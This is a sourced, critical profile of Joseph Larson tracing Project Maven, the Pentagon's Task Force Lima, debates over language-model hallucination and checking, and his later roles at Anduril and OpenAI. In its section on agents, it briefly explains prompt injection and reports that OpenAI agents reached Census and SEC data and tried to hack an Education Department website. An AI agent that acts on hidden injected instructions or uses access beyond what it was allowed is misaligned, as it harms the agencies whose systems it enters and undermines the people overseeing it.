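# Joseph Larson on generative AI and battlefield AI, from Project Maven to OpenAI

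## From Project Maven to the Pentagon's algorithmic warfare directorate, 2016 to 2023

Joseph P. Larson III, an American lawyer and former Marine Corps Reserve intelligence officer, runs the government business of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He has worked on military artificial intelligence in uniform, then as a senior civilian at the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025), and at other times for companies that sell to the department. He helped start Project Maven, the program that first brought modern machine learning into American combat operations, and later ran it. In 2022 he became the Pentagon's first deputy chief for algorithmic warfare, the department's term for applying data, software and machine learning to military operations.

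Larson took part in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and later served with a counterterrorism task force, according to Stanford Law School's *Lieutenant Colonel Joseph P. Larson III, United States Marine Corps Reserve*. That biography dates his law degree to 2010, while Potomac Officers Club's *Joe Larson*, a longer biography from his Pentagon years, dates it to 2009. He practiced antitrust and bankruptcy law at Sidley Austin and then moved into technology. He was head of AI policy and strategy at Palantir, a data-analysis company that later built Maven's main software. He ran business operations at Tulco Labs, a private equity firm that aimed to remake heavily regulated industries with machine learning. In the first of his two periods at Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons and sensors, he was a senior director and worked on command and control, surveillance and battle management. Neither biography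 dates these jobs, but the order in the longer one suggests that Anduril came last, after his first years at Maven.

### How Maven began

Sources differ on whether Project Maven started in 2016 or 2017 because it began as a working group in 2016 and became a program in 2017. Vincent (2023), in *Joe Larson, Pentagon’s algorithmic warfare chief, resigning from CDAO*, wrote that Larson helped found Maven in 2016, while the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), is dated 26 April 2017. According to his Stanford biography, Larson returned to active duty in 2016 in the office of the under secretary of defense for intelligence and led its first working group on AI. The group took its recommendations to the deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work, who then turned the group into the Maven team.

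The evidence for Larson's share in founding Maven comes from official biographies and reporting that repeats them. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the fullest history of the program, Kraus (2026) credits the idea to Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven from 2017. In that account, Work asked for a demonstration, and a colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared. Work was impressed and approved the project. Kraus does not mention Larson. The two accounts could both be true, since Cukor's idea may well have come through a working group. Larson's title at Maven was deputy chief, which Defense Daily also gave to another officer, Lt. Col. Garry Floyd, in May 2018.

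### What the software did

The Pentagon had more drone video than its analysts could watch, as Gregory Allen described in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 2017. A single drone of the types Maven started with produced many terabytes of data a day, Allen (2017) wrote, and a team of analysts working around the clock could get through only a fraction of that. Nobody looked at most of the footage. Much of the analysts' work was counting cars or people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or a slide. Outside experts had advised the Pentagon to begin with a narrow task that had plenty of data, where no lives depended on the result and an occasional failure would do little harm, and drone video seemed to meet those conditions.

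Maven used supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have already labelled. The team first had to label what each image in its stored footage showed. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, Cukor told a conference in 2017 that the team was starting with 38 classes of objects that mattered in the fight against the Islamic State. People labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets, according to Allen, and the team wanted a million by the end of January 2018. It needed that many because the same truck looks different depending on the altitude, the angle, the sharpness of the image and whether it is in a crowd.

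Maven used the labelled images to train a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. The network classified each image, and the training procedure adjusted the values until the classifications matched the human labels. Ordinary Pentagon computers could not handle this, so Maven built its own clusters of graphics processors. The trained detector ran on new video and flagged whatever it classified as an object of interest, such as a vehicle or a person, and an analyst checked whether each flag was right. Developers collected users' complaints and released new versions. In his memo, Work directed them to fit the results into existing military systems in 90-day rounds. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work.

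He also told the 2017 audience that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon". But Cukor and his backers meant from the outset to use AI to target people and objects, according to Manson in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from the book. The two claims are compatible, because software can help a person find a target without choosing one. Still, the plan went well beyond relieving tired analysts. Manson does not say in the excerpt whether Larson shared that plan.

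### Somalia and Google

Work wanted algorithms in the field by the end of 2017, and the team met the deadline. Within weeks, Allen reported "strong praise" from military intelligence users and called the success "frankly incredible". But in Manson's account of the first deployment, as Kraus relates it, special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. A Maven contractor then worked with them, and over time they found that the models could sometimes help by picking out people and vehicles. During one live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even after these improvements, more than half of the detections were wrong.

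Manson's version deserves more weight on this point because she drew on hundreds of interviews over several years, while Allen was describing a program that had been in use for a few weeks. An error rate above one half also affects how to read the phrase "an analyst checks the result", since anyone who accepted every flag would have been wrong more often than right. The figure covers only false alarms, so it doesn't show how many real objects the software failed to flag.

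Cukor defended sending such software to war before it was ready or reliable. He argued that only battlefield use would improve it and teach a new generation of fighters when to trust it. Manson calls the decision one of Cukor's most controversial. The Somalia episode partly supports his argument, since the software improved once a contractor sat down with the people using it, but at first those people had a tool they could not use.

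In 2018 Maven spread to more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, and its algorithms began to handle text, photographs and security camera feeds as well as drone video. That year employees at Google, one of the contractors, discovered their company's part in the program and protested. Google decided not to renew its contract and published AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance work, a promise it dropped less than seven years later. The protest affected Maven less than the publicity suggested. Google's algorithms continued to support operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then kept using them, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

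By then Larson had left Maven, where his active duty ended in 2019. In June 2020 he gave two hour-long interviews to the podcast "Holding the Line". According to the published descriptions, *Episode 12* (Snodgrass, 2020) covered the national security strategy behind the Pentagon's pursuit of AI, and *Episode 13* (Snodgrass, 2020) covered lessons and pitfalls for any organization that wants to use AI. The descriptions don't quote Larson, so they are not evidence of what he thought about Somalia, Google or targeting.

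In 2018 Cukor had begun work on a single screen that would show data, video and detections together, and Palantir's prototype for it grew into the Maven Smart System. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps started testing the system for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used it to pass "points of interest", meaning possible targets, to Ukrainian forces. It passed 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. US forces reportedly used a much extended version of the software in the 2026 war against Iran.

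### The division of 2022

Larson returned to Maven as its chief, but exactly when is unclear. According to Kraus, Cukor was in charge until late 2021. The Potomac Officers Club biography lists Larson as chief before June 2022, on loan from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery from satellites and aircraft. But Cameron Stanley's official biography, CDAO's *Cameron Stanley*, lists Stanley as chief of Maven from 2021 to 2022. Stanley may have held the post from late 2021 and Larson for some months in 2022, but this is a guess, because neither biography gives months or mentions the other man. Vincent also describes Larson as a former leader of Maven, so how long he led it is more in doubt than whether he did.

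However long it lasted, it fell in the months when the Pentagon was breaking up the program. In April 2022, Vice Adm. Robert Sharp, then head of the NGA, announced that his agency would take operational control of Maven's geospatial side, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s flagship AI effort, Project Maven, moves to NGA* (2022). This covered the labelled data, algorithms, testing and platform. A late federal budget delayed the handover until January 2023, according to C4ISRNET's *Geospatial-intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI*.

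The rest went to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the deputy secretary of defense had created in February 2022 by merging the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service, the office of the chief data officer and the team behind Advana, the Pentagon's main data platform. Most offices at that level write policy and supervise, but the CDAO was also instructed "to do and deliver," its first chief, Craig Martell, told Congress in March 2024. His written testimony, *Statement for the Record* (Martell, 2024), lists Maven's non-geospatial projects among the things his office was still paying for, along with licenses for the Maven Smart System at several commands. According to a Department of Defense budget document, Maven's work beyond imagery included acoustic intelligence, captured enemy material and publicly available information.

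Larson was appointed in June 2022, when the CDAO declared itself fully operational. He was one of five deputies with their own fields, and the other four covered acquisition, policy, business platforms and digital services. Nextgov's *With New Hires, Pentagon’s AI Office Reaches Full Operating Capability* (2022) also named him head of the office's Responsible AI division, but this looks like a mistake, since the article's next lines give that job to Diane Staheli, who had worked on AI ethics at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

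### The directorate's work

The image detection that had made Maven famous now belonged to the NGA, and Larson's new directorate did other work. The closest thing to an official account of that work is a draft press release that a CDAO spokesperson sent Vincent in October 2023, when Larson announced that he would resign effective 1 February 2024. It credits him with "major accomplishments" and names Alpha-1, Project Harbinger and the creation of Task Force Lima, the Pentagon's study group on generative AI. The wider office also ran the AI and Data Accelerator, which sent data teams to the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in each region of the world.

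Harbinger applies machine learning to underwater sound to pick out vessels from the noise of the sea. Capt. John McGunnigle, a submarine officer, took charge of it in August 2018, when it was part of Maven, according to the U.S. Navy's *NWDC Guest Speaker Series* (2020). Larson's directorate therefore inherited the project and developed it further. Manson reports that algorithms developed under Maven now run in the sonar systems of the United States, Britain and Australia.

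Alpha-1, the more ambitious project, grew out of a problem that Maven had met first. Maven had labelled its own images and built its own computing systems from scratch, and Allen predicted in 2017 that every later military AI program would need its own plan for labelling data. His prediction largely came true. Capt. Xavier Lugo, a division chief in the directorate, said at a CSIS event in Washington in March 2024 that mature programs had each bought labelling for themselves. He said the government sometimes did not own the labelled data or could not share it, and the tools did not work together, according to the think tank's transcript, *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024).

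Lugo described Alpha-1 as a portfolio of services, not a platform. Its builders provided what anyone making an AI model needs, which the Pentagon calls "scaffolding", and left the models to the program offices that had the problem to solve. The first service was labelling. A program could submit images and get labels back, and if it needed fewer than planned, the spare capacity went to another program. Early customers included Harbinger and Smart Sensor, which puts detection software aboard a Reaper drone so that the aircraft need not transmit all its video. The Army's AI program, Project Linchpin, also joined and, by Lugo's estimate, got its labelling 18 months to two years sooner than its own schedule allowed. Participation was voluntary, but programs that took part had to make their data available to the rest of the Pentagon and keep it compatible with other systems.

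The other services were at earlier stages. They included testing tools and shared catalogues where one program could find models that another had built. For autonomous vehicles, there were separate simulators for a single craft and for a fleet on a mission. Lugo said Alpha-1 supported perception software, which works out what a sensor has picked up, while individual program offices remained responsible for the software that commands the vehicle. That distinction matters for judging the directorate's part in autonomous weapons.

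The draft press release refers to the "completion" of these accomplishments, which is too strong for Alpha-1. Seven weeks after Larson left, Martell still described the labelling service in testimony as a pilot and the shared development platform as a demonstration with five commercial products. Four days later, Lugo said that the work up to then had been planning, and that Alpha-1 had just received its first dedicated money, in the spending bill Congress passed that month.

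## Task Force Lima and the reliability of language models, 2023 to 2024

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by the following summer many people in the military wanted to use it. The Pentagon had no settled view on whether they should, for what, or with which safeguards. On 10 August 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima to work that out within 18 months. Larson's directorate took on the job while Alpha-1 was still mostly a plan. The task force was named after the radio alphabet's word for L because its planners had at first looked mainly at large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict, and so produce, language. They later widened the subject to all generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, but kept the name.

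In the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Hicks told the task force to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" generative AI across the department. Its job was to speed up promising projects, bring scattered research efforts into one community, and assess what would have to change in training, staffing, equipment and policy. It also had to teach people to use the tools responsibly and coordinate with other agencies, allies, universities and companies.

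In the memo, Hicks made the CDAO chair of the task force "through its Algorithmic Warfare Directorate", which Larson led, though she did not name him. Capt. Xavier Lugo, the Navy supply officer who also worked on Alpha-1, ran the task force day to day as its mission commander (CDAO, 2023). He had a core team of about 15 and about 500 contacts elsewhere in the department.

The task force could only make recommendations and had no authority to publish guidance itself, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima's exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*. Its lessons went to a working council on responsible AI, and larger questions went through the CDAO's own council to the deputy secretary's management group. The military services could set stricter rules than the Pentagon's. The Space Force did so that autumn by temporarily barring its staff from using web-based tools like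 ChatGPT. Lugo knew about the order beforehand and saw no reason to try to change it.

### Larson at Google Cloud Next

Later in August, Larson spoke about the task force on a panel at Google Cloud Next, Google's cloud computing conference, and asked the industry for help. He was a former chief of Project Maven, which had led to protests at Google five years earlier. The main report of his remarks is DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima spurs movement in the DOD to understand generative AI* (2023).

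Larson called generative AI a "technology that leaked from the laboratory" and said the department had to prepare quickly for it to become part of ordinary work. He explained that the task force came out of concern about the "enormous risks of the technology being misapplied, misused and misunderstood" in the department's workflows. He also saw possible benefits for a huge organization with many problems that AI might help solve, but called them "potential, but unrealized and unproved". He was less enthusiastic than Hicks, who wrote in her memo that the technology could be transformative.

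He said the task force wanted to learn how to measure the performance of models and to better understand the metrics and frameworks for responsible AI. It would also define strategy and guidance around those frameworks, build the infrastructure needed to manage data, and identify the most valuable uses of the technology.

Maven's detector had one job, and its developers could score it against images that people had labelled. A language model's performance is harder to measure because the model will answer a question about almost anything, and a good score at summarizing reports is little evidence that it can explain a repair manual well. The task force could not know what to measure until it knew what people wanted the models for.

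Larson told the audience that generative AI was "taking up a lot of our bandwidth right now". He asked technology companies for advice "not just in terms of your products" but also on how the technology would affect the department more broadly. The request made sense because those companies had most of the expertise, but many of them also had products to sell.

The DefenseScoop article adds, in the writer's words and not Larson's, that the rapid spread of generative AI had disrupted the Pentagon's usual order of research, validation, testing and deployment. Normally the department controls who gets a new tool and can hold it back until testing is over. But anyone with a browser, including soldiers, could use ChatGPT before the Pentagon had tested it. The Pentagon urged its staff not to type government information into public models, which protected the information but didn't help anyone judge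 whether an answer was correct.

A month later, Larson and Brian Raymond, founder of the software company Unstructured, had a 25-minute session called "The Pentagon's AI/ML Evolution" at The AI Conference (2023), held in San Francisco on 26 and 27 September. The organizers posted recordings of the presentations, but there seems to be no transcript or press report of this one. There is also a 42-minute video of the earlier panel, Google Cloud's *Supercharging the public sector with AI* (2023), and DefenseScoop quoted only a few sentences from it.

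Larson does not discuss hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements as fluently as true ones, in any published quotation from these months. He may have had it in mind when he used the word "misunderstood", but that is a guess. Lugo and Larson's superior, Craig Martell, made the Pentagon's public argument about hallucination.

### Martell's argument about checking

In May 2023, before the task force existed, Martell, who had run machine learning at Lyft, told a conference in Baltimore that he was "scared to death" of how people might use ChatGPT, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's AI Chief Is 'Scared to Death' of ChatGPT*. He feared that people would trust it too much and that the companies behind it were not providing the right safeguards or a way to validate its output.

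He gave a fuller version at the hacker conference DEF CON on 11 August, the day after Hicks signed her memo. In the talk, which VentureBeat reported, he explained that a language model predicts the next word from the words before it. Its developers aim for fluency, but a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. People evolved to treat fluent speakers as reasoning beings, so nothing in the text makes the reader suspicious.

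Someone also has to find the mistakes in the generated text. Martell asked the audience to imagine 30 paragraphs of it and say how easily they could pick out the fabrications. People also tend to ask a model about subjects they don't know well, which makes errors harder for them to notice. He called this checking a "high cognitive load", and it is central to his case. A tool that writes a report in seconds saves little time if a person must then spend hours verifying it.

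For some uses he wanted what engineers call five nines, or 99.999% correctness. His example was a soldier in the field who asks how to set up a new piece of equipment, connects widget A to widget B as the model instructs, "and it blows up". Over 100,000 answers, a model with 99.999% accuracy makes one mistake on average, compared with 1,000 for a model with 99% accuracy. If errors are independent, a soldier who asks 100 questions has about a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong answer from the 99% model and about a 0.1% chance from the 99.999% model.

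Five nines is also very hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a model errs no more than once in 100,000 answers, testers would need roughly 300,000 answers without a single error. Someone would have to check each answer, which would take 5,000 hours at a minute apiece. The number seems more useful as a warning about where not to use a chatbot than as a test one could realistically pass in 2023.

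Martell did not demand the same reliability for every use. In an interview that autumn for SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*, he suggested that first drafts of text or computer code might be low-risk, because a person would edit the text and a compiler would process the code. He thought looking up information might work too, if users could validate the facts. The code example is weaker, since a program can compile and still do the wrong thing. But the general rule of accepting errors where they are easy to catch is sensible enough.

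He held this view until he left. In March 2024 he told a House subcommittee that hallucination "hasn't gone away yet" and that some research suggested it never would (*Pentagon's outgoing AI chief warns Congress on safety, accuracy risks*, Washington Technology, 2024). He was "very uncomfortable" with output that was difficult to validate. He also maintained that language models do not reason, a claim about the models of 2023. His argument about checking does not depend on that claim, only on models sometimes making errors that are hard to tell from correct answers.

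### The case for moving faster

Other officials were more eager. The day before Martell's Baltimore talk, Lt. Gen. Robert Skinner, who headed the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, had used ChatGPT to write part of a speech. Skinner told reporters that he was not generally scared, and that the department could meet the challenge of using AI correctly. His technology chief, Steve Wallace, was looking at using it for back-office work, contract writing and data labelling. Martell was unconvinced even about labelling, and said the automated tools for it "just don't work".

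Those remarks convey a mood more than an argument, but there were good arguments for speed. Lugo made one at a Pentagon symposium in February 2024, as Nextgov's *DOD's generative AI task force looks for 'blind spots'* (2024) reported. He argued that only by using the technology would people become comfortable with it and the department learn its limits. Cukor had defended Maven's early deployment on much the same grounds. The stakes were lower this time because Lugo was starting with what he called low-risk mission areas rather than live raids.

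Staff without an approved tool might also paste sensitive information into a public one. The task force eventually made this point itself and recommended expanding the military's own experimental chatbots, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, to give people an alternative.

Hicks came closer to answering Martell, whose main objection was the time spent on checking. At a press briefing in the autumn of 2023, she conceded that most commercial language models were not yet mature enough to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. But some parts of the department had adapted models to particular tasks using their own data, and she thought these might make fewer factual errors, partly because their builders could design them to cite sources. A model that cites sources can still be wrong, so a reader has to check that the source supports the sentence, but citations make that check much quicker.

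His 99.999% figure also lacks a human baseline. A junior officer summarizing thousands of documents will make mistakes too, and for many jobs the useful comparison is between people working with and without the tool. The Pentagon ran such a test in March 2024.

Larson had left by then. Vincent had reported his resignation in October 2023, about ten weeks after the task force began, and it took effect on 1 February 2024. A CDAO spokesperson gave no reason and said the office was only starting to look for a replacement. Larson was therefore in his post for less than six of the task force's sixteen months, and its later conclusions are not evidence of his views.

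### How the task force sorted and tested uses

Lugo said at CSIS in March 2024 that the task force's work had three parts, which he called learn, accelerate and guide. To learn, the task force opened an online portal and asked the whole department how it would use generative AI. Proposals came from junior enlisted personnel and from Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. There were about 180 by November 2023 and close to 230 by March. Lugo's team grouped them by the capability people wanted, and he told the February symposium that about 60% were just requests for a chatbot.

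Even the dull requests carried risks. Lugo gave the example of a tool that summarizes a person's email, which could leave out the one message about a mandatory meeting with their boss. A reader can check a false statement in the summary against its source, but the only sure way to find an omission is to read all the email.

To deal with this, the CDAO's leaders had asked the task force for an acceptability criterion and a maturity model. The criterion would set how well a language model must perform a task, such as summarizing, for a given use. The maturity model would rate how well each language model actually performed. Lugo compared the criteria to road conditions and the models to self-driving cars, which may be good enough for one road but not another. This approach turned Martell's argument into a procedure that made the required accuracy depend on the job.

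The task force drafted interim guidance with two main points: existing policies still applied, and a human was always accountable. An officer who put a model's mistake in a report could not blame Google or OpenAI for it. This rule assigned responsibility for errors but did not make them easier to find. Lugo dated the guidance to within 30 days of the task force's founding, but DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima chief gives first look at DOD's vision* (2023) has him saying in late September 2023 that it would come soon, and its release was not reported until November. He was probably dating the draft.

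To move faster, the task force planned places where staff could try models on real military data. Lugo called everything outside the Pentagon "the wild", the department "the zoo", and the isolated computing environments inside it "the cages". A chaplain drafting a sermon could use a public tool, but anyone working with sensitive data needed a cage. The newest models were in the wild, and a copy kept in a cage soon became outdated. Lugo had presented this problem to industry as a challenge.

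The March test took place in the ninth Global Information Dominance Experiment, one of a series the CDAO ran every 90 days. Participants from several combatant commands had a short time to recommend how to get supplies from one location to another. Some had a generative AI tool that displayed its sources, so they could see whether it was hallucinating, and the others worked without one. Col. Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran the series, said the technology was proving valuable for certain uses, such as searching public information for changes like new roads and producing first drafts for a person to edit. His account is decent evidence that military planners liked the tools, but he gave no scores, times or error counts, so it doesn't show how often the tools were wrong.

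Nearly all of these safeguards rely on a knowledgeable person checking the output, and Lugo raised a problem with this that Martell had not. In DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima preps new space for generative AI experimentation*, he said that today's experts gained their expertise by doing the laborious work that a model would take over. He wondered whether the military would still have such people in a generation or two, a question that a longer trial of the software would not answer.

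In September 2023 the Pentagon had not decided whether to build its own models. Six months later Lugo said there was "no point" in competing with the handful of companies that built the large general models, which cost around half a billion dollars each and needed constant updates. The department might still adapt models to its own purposes, but the underlying technology would come from outside.

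### Closure in December 2024

Radha Plumb, who had succeeded Martell, announced the end of the task force on 11 December 2024, two months before its 18-month term was due to finish. According to Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell*, she said it had made so much progress, and its recommendations were so concrete, that the department was moving to execution. The task force had itself recommended closing as a separate unit and dividing its work among permanent offices, according to CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), the public part of its final report.

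The task force found that hallucination, security weaknesses, models that could not explain their answers and a shortage of good testing methods limited where the Pentagon could use generative AI. Even the most advanced pilot projects were running short of computing power, and purchasing rules designed for hardware were an obstacle. The task force wanted more pilots with testers embedded in them, quicker security approvals, plain-language guidance for users and licenses for the most capable commercial models. It advised the Pentagon to rely on commercial products and to do its own research only where those fell short of military needs.

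The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell replaced Task Force Lima. The CDAO ran it with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. Its planned initial funding was $100 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell*. Of this, $35 million was for four pilots, $40 million for contracts with small businesses, $20 million for computing power and test environments, and $5 million for quick experiments with users.

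The task force had sorted its proposals into 15 areas of use, which the cell took over. Seven were administrative, such as finance and health records. The other eight were for warfighting and included command and control, weapons development and autonomous systems, although Lugo had put low-risk work first in 2023.

The executive summary doesn't include the acceptability criteria, the maturity model or anything like Martell's five nines. They may be in the unpublished part of the report. Plumb told reporters that the department had its own reliability standards for generative AI and that the level required for deployment would vary "use case by use case", but she gave no figures. A year later the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to its whole workforce.

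## Larson at Anduril and OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

Larson returned to Anduril within ten weeks of leaving the Pentagon, this time as senior vice president and chief of staff. The company, founded in 2017, builds command and control systems and various drones, and its customers include the United States, Britain and Australia, according to SpaceDaily's *OpenAI to partner with military defense tech company* (2024). In congressional testimony, Anduril listed investments in rocket motors in Mississippi, robotic undersea vehicles in Rhode Island and Sydney, and "launched effects," small drones that troops release from aircraft or vehicles, in Georgia. Lattice, the software behind these products, combines thousands of data streams into a live three-dimensional command center, according to Anduril's description in an Oracle press release.

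Sources differ on Larson's job title. Potomac Officers Club's *Joseph Larson*, a newer biography than the one from his Pentagon years, calls him chief of staff, as does CSIS. Wash100 (2026), an awards page from the trade publisher Executive Mosaic, calls him senior vice president of national security operations. He may have held one post after the other. None of the three sources describes his daily work or connects him with a particular product.

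On 9 April 2024 the podcast "All Quiet on the Second Front" released an interview with Larson. Second Front's *Ep 48. Frontiers of Conflict* (2024) has the audio and a short description, but no transcript. The announced subjects were algorithmic warfare, the use of AI in defense, the relationship between fast-moving technology and policy, and the effect of recent world events on strategy. The description doesn't mention language models.

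### The partnership on drone defense

Anduril and OpenAI announced a partnership on 4 December 2024, while Larson was at Anduril. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024), they planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations so that the combined systems could "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time". Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, said the work would help operators make faster and more accurate decisions under pressure. The article quotes Schimpf and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but does not mention Larson, so his part in the deal, if any, is unknown.

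OpenAI had removed a ban on military uses from its policies less than a year earlier. Its rival Anthropic had partnered with Palantir a month earlier to offer its Claude models to American intelligence and defense agencies.

Drone defense is a hard case for Martell's rule of accepting a model's errors where people can easily catch them. An operator with a drone approaching may have only seconds to catch an error, while an officer can reread a draft memo. ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), a reprint of the companies' joint release, also includes older aircraft with crews among the threats, so mistaking one kind of aircraft for another could kill people. But a slow human decision can also kill people when the drone is real, and the companies were proposing to help operators, not replace them.

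### The move to OpenAI

Larson joined OpenAI in July 2025, according to Wash100. He leads OpenAI for Government, a unit that OpenAI created to combine its existing government work, including ChatGPT Gov, a version of the chatbot for public agencies, and its projects with the national laboratories. He also deals with state, local and foreign governments.

The unit began by offering ChatGPT to the whole federal executive branch for $1 per agency for a year, under a 2025 agreement. The successor agreement, which runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028, drops the usual license fee of $15 a month per user and halves the usage charge, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). About 23 million public employees are eligible, and more than a million already had access. With no license fee, OpenAI's income from these customers depends on how much they use the models.

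Larson still held the post in July 2026, when he joined the board of Arkenstone Defense, which helps commercial companies meet the requirements for selling to the government. ExecutiveBiz's *Joseph Larson Joins Arkenstone Defense’s Board as Lead Independent Director* is the latest dated source confirming his position. He probably still heads the government business in December 2026.

### From individual users to institutions

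Larson first set out his view of the new job on a panel at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit on 12 September 2025. He said ChatGPT had more than 800 million users "every day", according to DefenseScoop's *Transparency is key as AI gets smarter, experts say* (2025). OpenAI was then publishing weekly figures, so "every day" was probably a slip. He argued that individuals had already adopted AI, and that the harder question was what adoption looks like for an institution. He thought institutional adoption would take a partnership covering infrastructure, data and, above all, security.

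He was especially concerned about agents, programs that use a language model to take actions as well as answer questions. He asked what happens to security when AI becomes something "actually operating in your environment and that has its own controls and authorities". A person can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent may delete a file or send a message before anyone looks. Another panelist, Anthropic's security chief Jason Clinton, expected it to take about three years to solve prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads. The worry proved reasonable a year later, when DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that OpenAI's own agents had reached Census and SEC data and tried to hack the Education Department's website.

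Larson developed these ideas in a keynote to government contractors on 26 February 2026, a date given in GovCon Wire's *Potomac Officers Club Books OpenAI and Anthropic Leaders*. The fullest account, GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Executive* (2026), is friendly, since the site belongs to Executive Mosaic, which had just given Larson an award. By then, unlike in 2023, he was selling the product he was talking about.

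Larson first said that buyers look at what a user sees on the screen when they should ask whether they have the infrastructure to run agents. An agent needs more infrastructure than a chatbot because it calls the model again after each step to decide what to do next, and it needs access to the files and databases that the task involves. Larson said that when enthusiastic officials came to see him, he asked what computing they had, and it often did not match their hopes. Building infrastructure for data had been one of his aims for Task Force Lima. The task force, which had nothing to sell, later found that even advanced pilots were short of computing power, so his argument has good independent support. The argument also suits a supplier, because it offers an explanation for disappointing results other than the model.

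He then warned officials not to expect a commercial model to perform as well, or as safely, in government work as it does elsewhere. "You can't just slap these into sensitive public sector domains," he said. He had raised a similar concern in 2023 about people misapplying the technology. The warning went somewhat against his commercial interest, since he was telling buyers that the ordinary product might not be enough, although OpenAI does sell special versions.

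His claim about budgets is much harder to assess. He said the agencies that use AI best spend a large part of their AI money on trust and safety, not just on the application, but GovCon Wire reports no examples or percentages. Even if the pattern is real, well-run agencies may be better both at using AI and at paying for safeguards. In 2023 Larson had wanted the Pentagon to learn how to measure a model's performance. Safety spending does not replace that measurement, because an agency can spend a lot on testing and still not know how often its model is wrong.

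Larson's view had changed most on what officials should do with the models. He said that many of them still asked about the tasks people used AI for in 2022, such as drafting emails, summarizing reports and doing basic analysis. The gap between what AI could do and how people used it, he said, was "not shrinking, it's growing". In 2023 he had called the benefits "unrealized and unproved" and wanted to find out which uses were most valuable. By 2026 he saw the problem as the models' unused ability. The models had improved enormously in between, which is a good reason to change his view, but a company that charges for usage also gains when its customers move from emails to agents.

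Officials may have good reason to stay with emails and summaries, because they can check them. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement gives examples of more ambitious work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention produced most first drafts of its literature reviews in under 30 minutes instead of days or months, and 92% of the participating experts reported productivity gains. Georgia's revenue department cut the time to digitize a tax form from up to two weeks to 15 minutes. But OpenAI gives no error rates and doesn't say how long people spent checking the results.

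Finally, Larson argued that reliability depends on contact between the people who build models and the people who use them. "You can't solve these reliability challenges in the abstract," he said, and the government could not deploy the tools without "meaningful feedback loops" to their builders. He thought federal purchasing rules were a poor fit for this and still largely reflected how the government bought military equipment before the Second World War. Maven's history supports his argument, since its detector became useful in Somalia only after a contractor sat down with the operators. But feedback to a supplier does not replace independent testing, because a laboratory can fix the failures that users report and still leave the customer without its own measure of how many remain.

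### ChatGPT on GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform is a practical test of these arguments. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and passed one million users in two months, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would join it. In June, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) gave the new launch date as early July. The service, ChatGPT Mil, opened on 31 August, almost seven months after the announcement.

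The known reason for the long wait is security. The launch followed months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). ChatGPT Mil had to meet Impact Level 5, a Pentagon standard for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified information (Military Times, 2026). Neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI seems to have explained publicly why the launch moved from early July to the end of August.

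The delay is equally consistent with Larson's warning that nobody can simply drop a commercial model into sensitive work and with his complaint about government procedure. The public record doesn't show how much of the time went to fixing real weaknesses rather than paperwork. Gemini was available from the platform's first day, so a long wait after the announcement was not inevitable. Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon had also planned to include, was still missing in August because of a dispute over limits on its use.

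GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million by the day ChatGPT Mil opened, according to Fortune (2026). Almost all of that growth must have come from Gemini, and there seems to be no published figure for ChatGPT Mil alone. The total is good evidence that military staff will try AI tools when the department provides them. It is weak evidence of institutional adoption, Larson's harder question, because someone who logged in once may count the same as someone who uses the platform all day.

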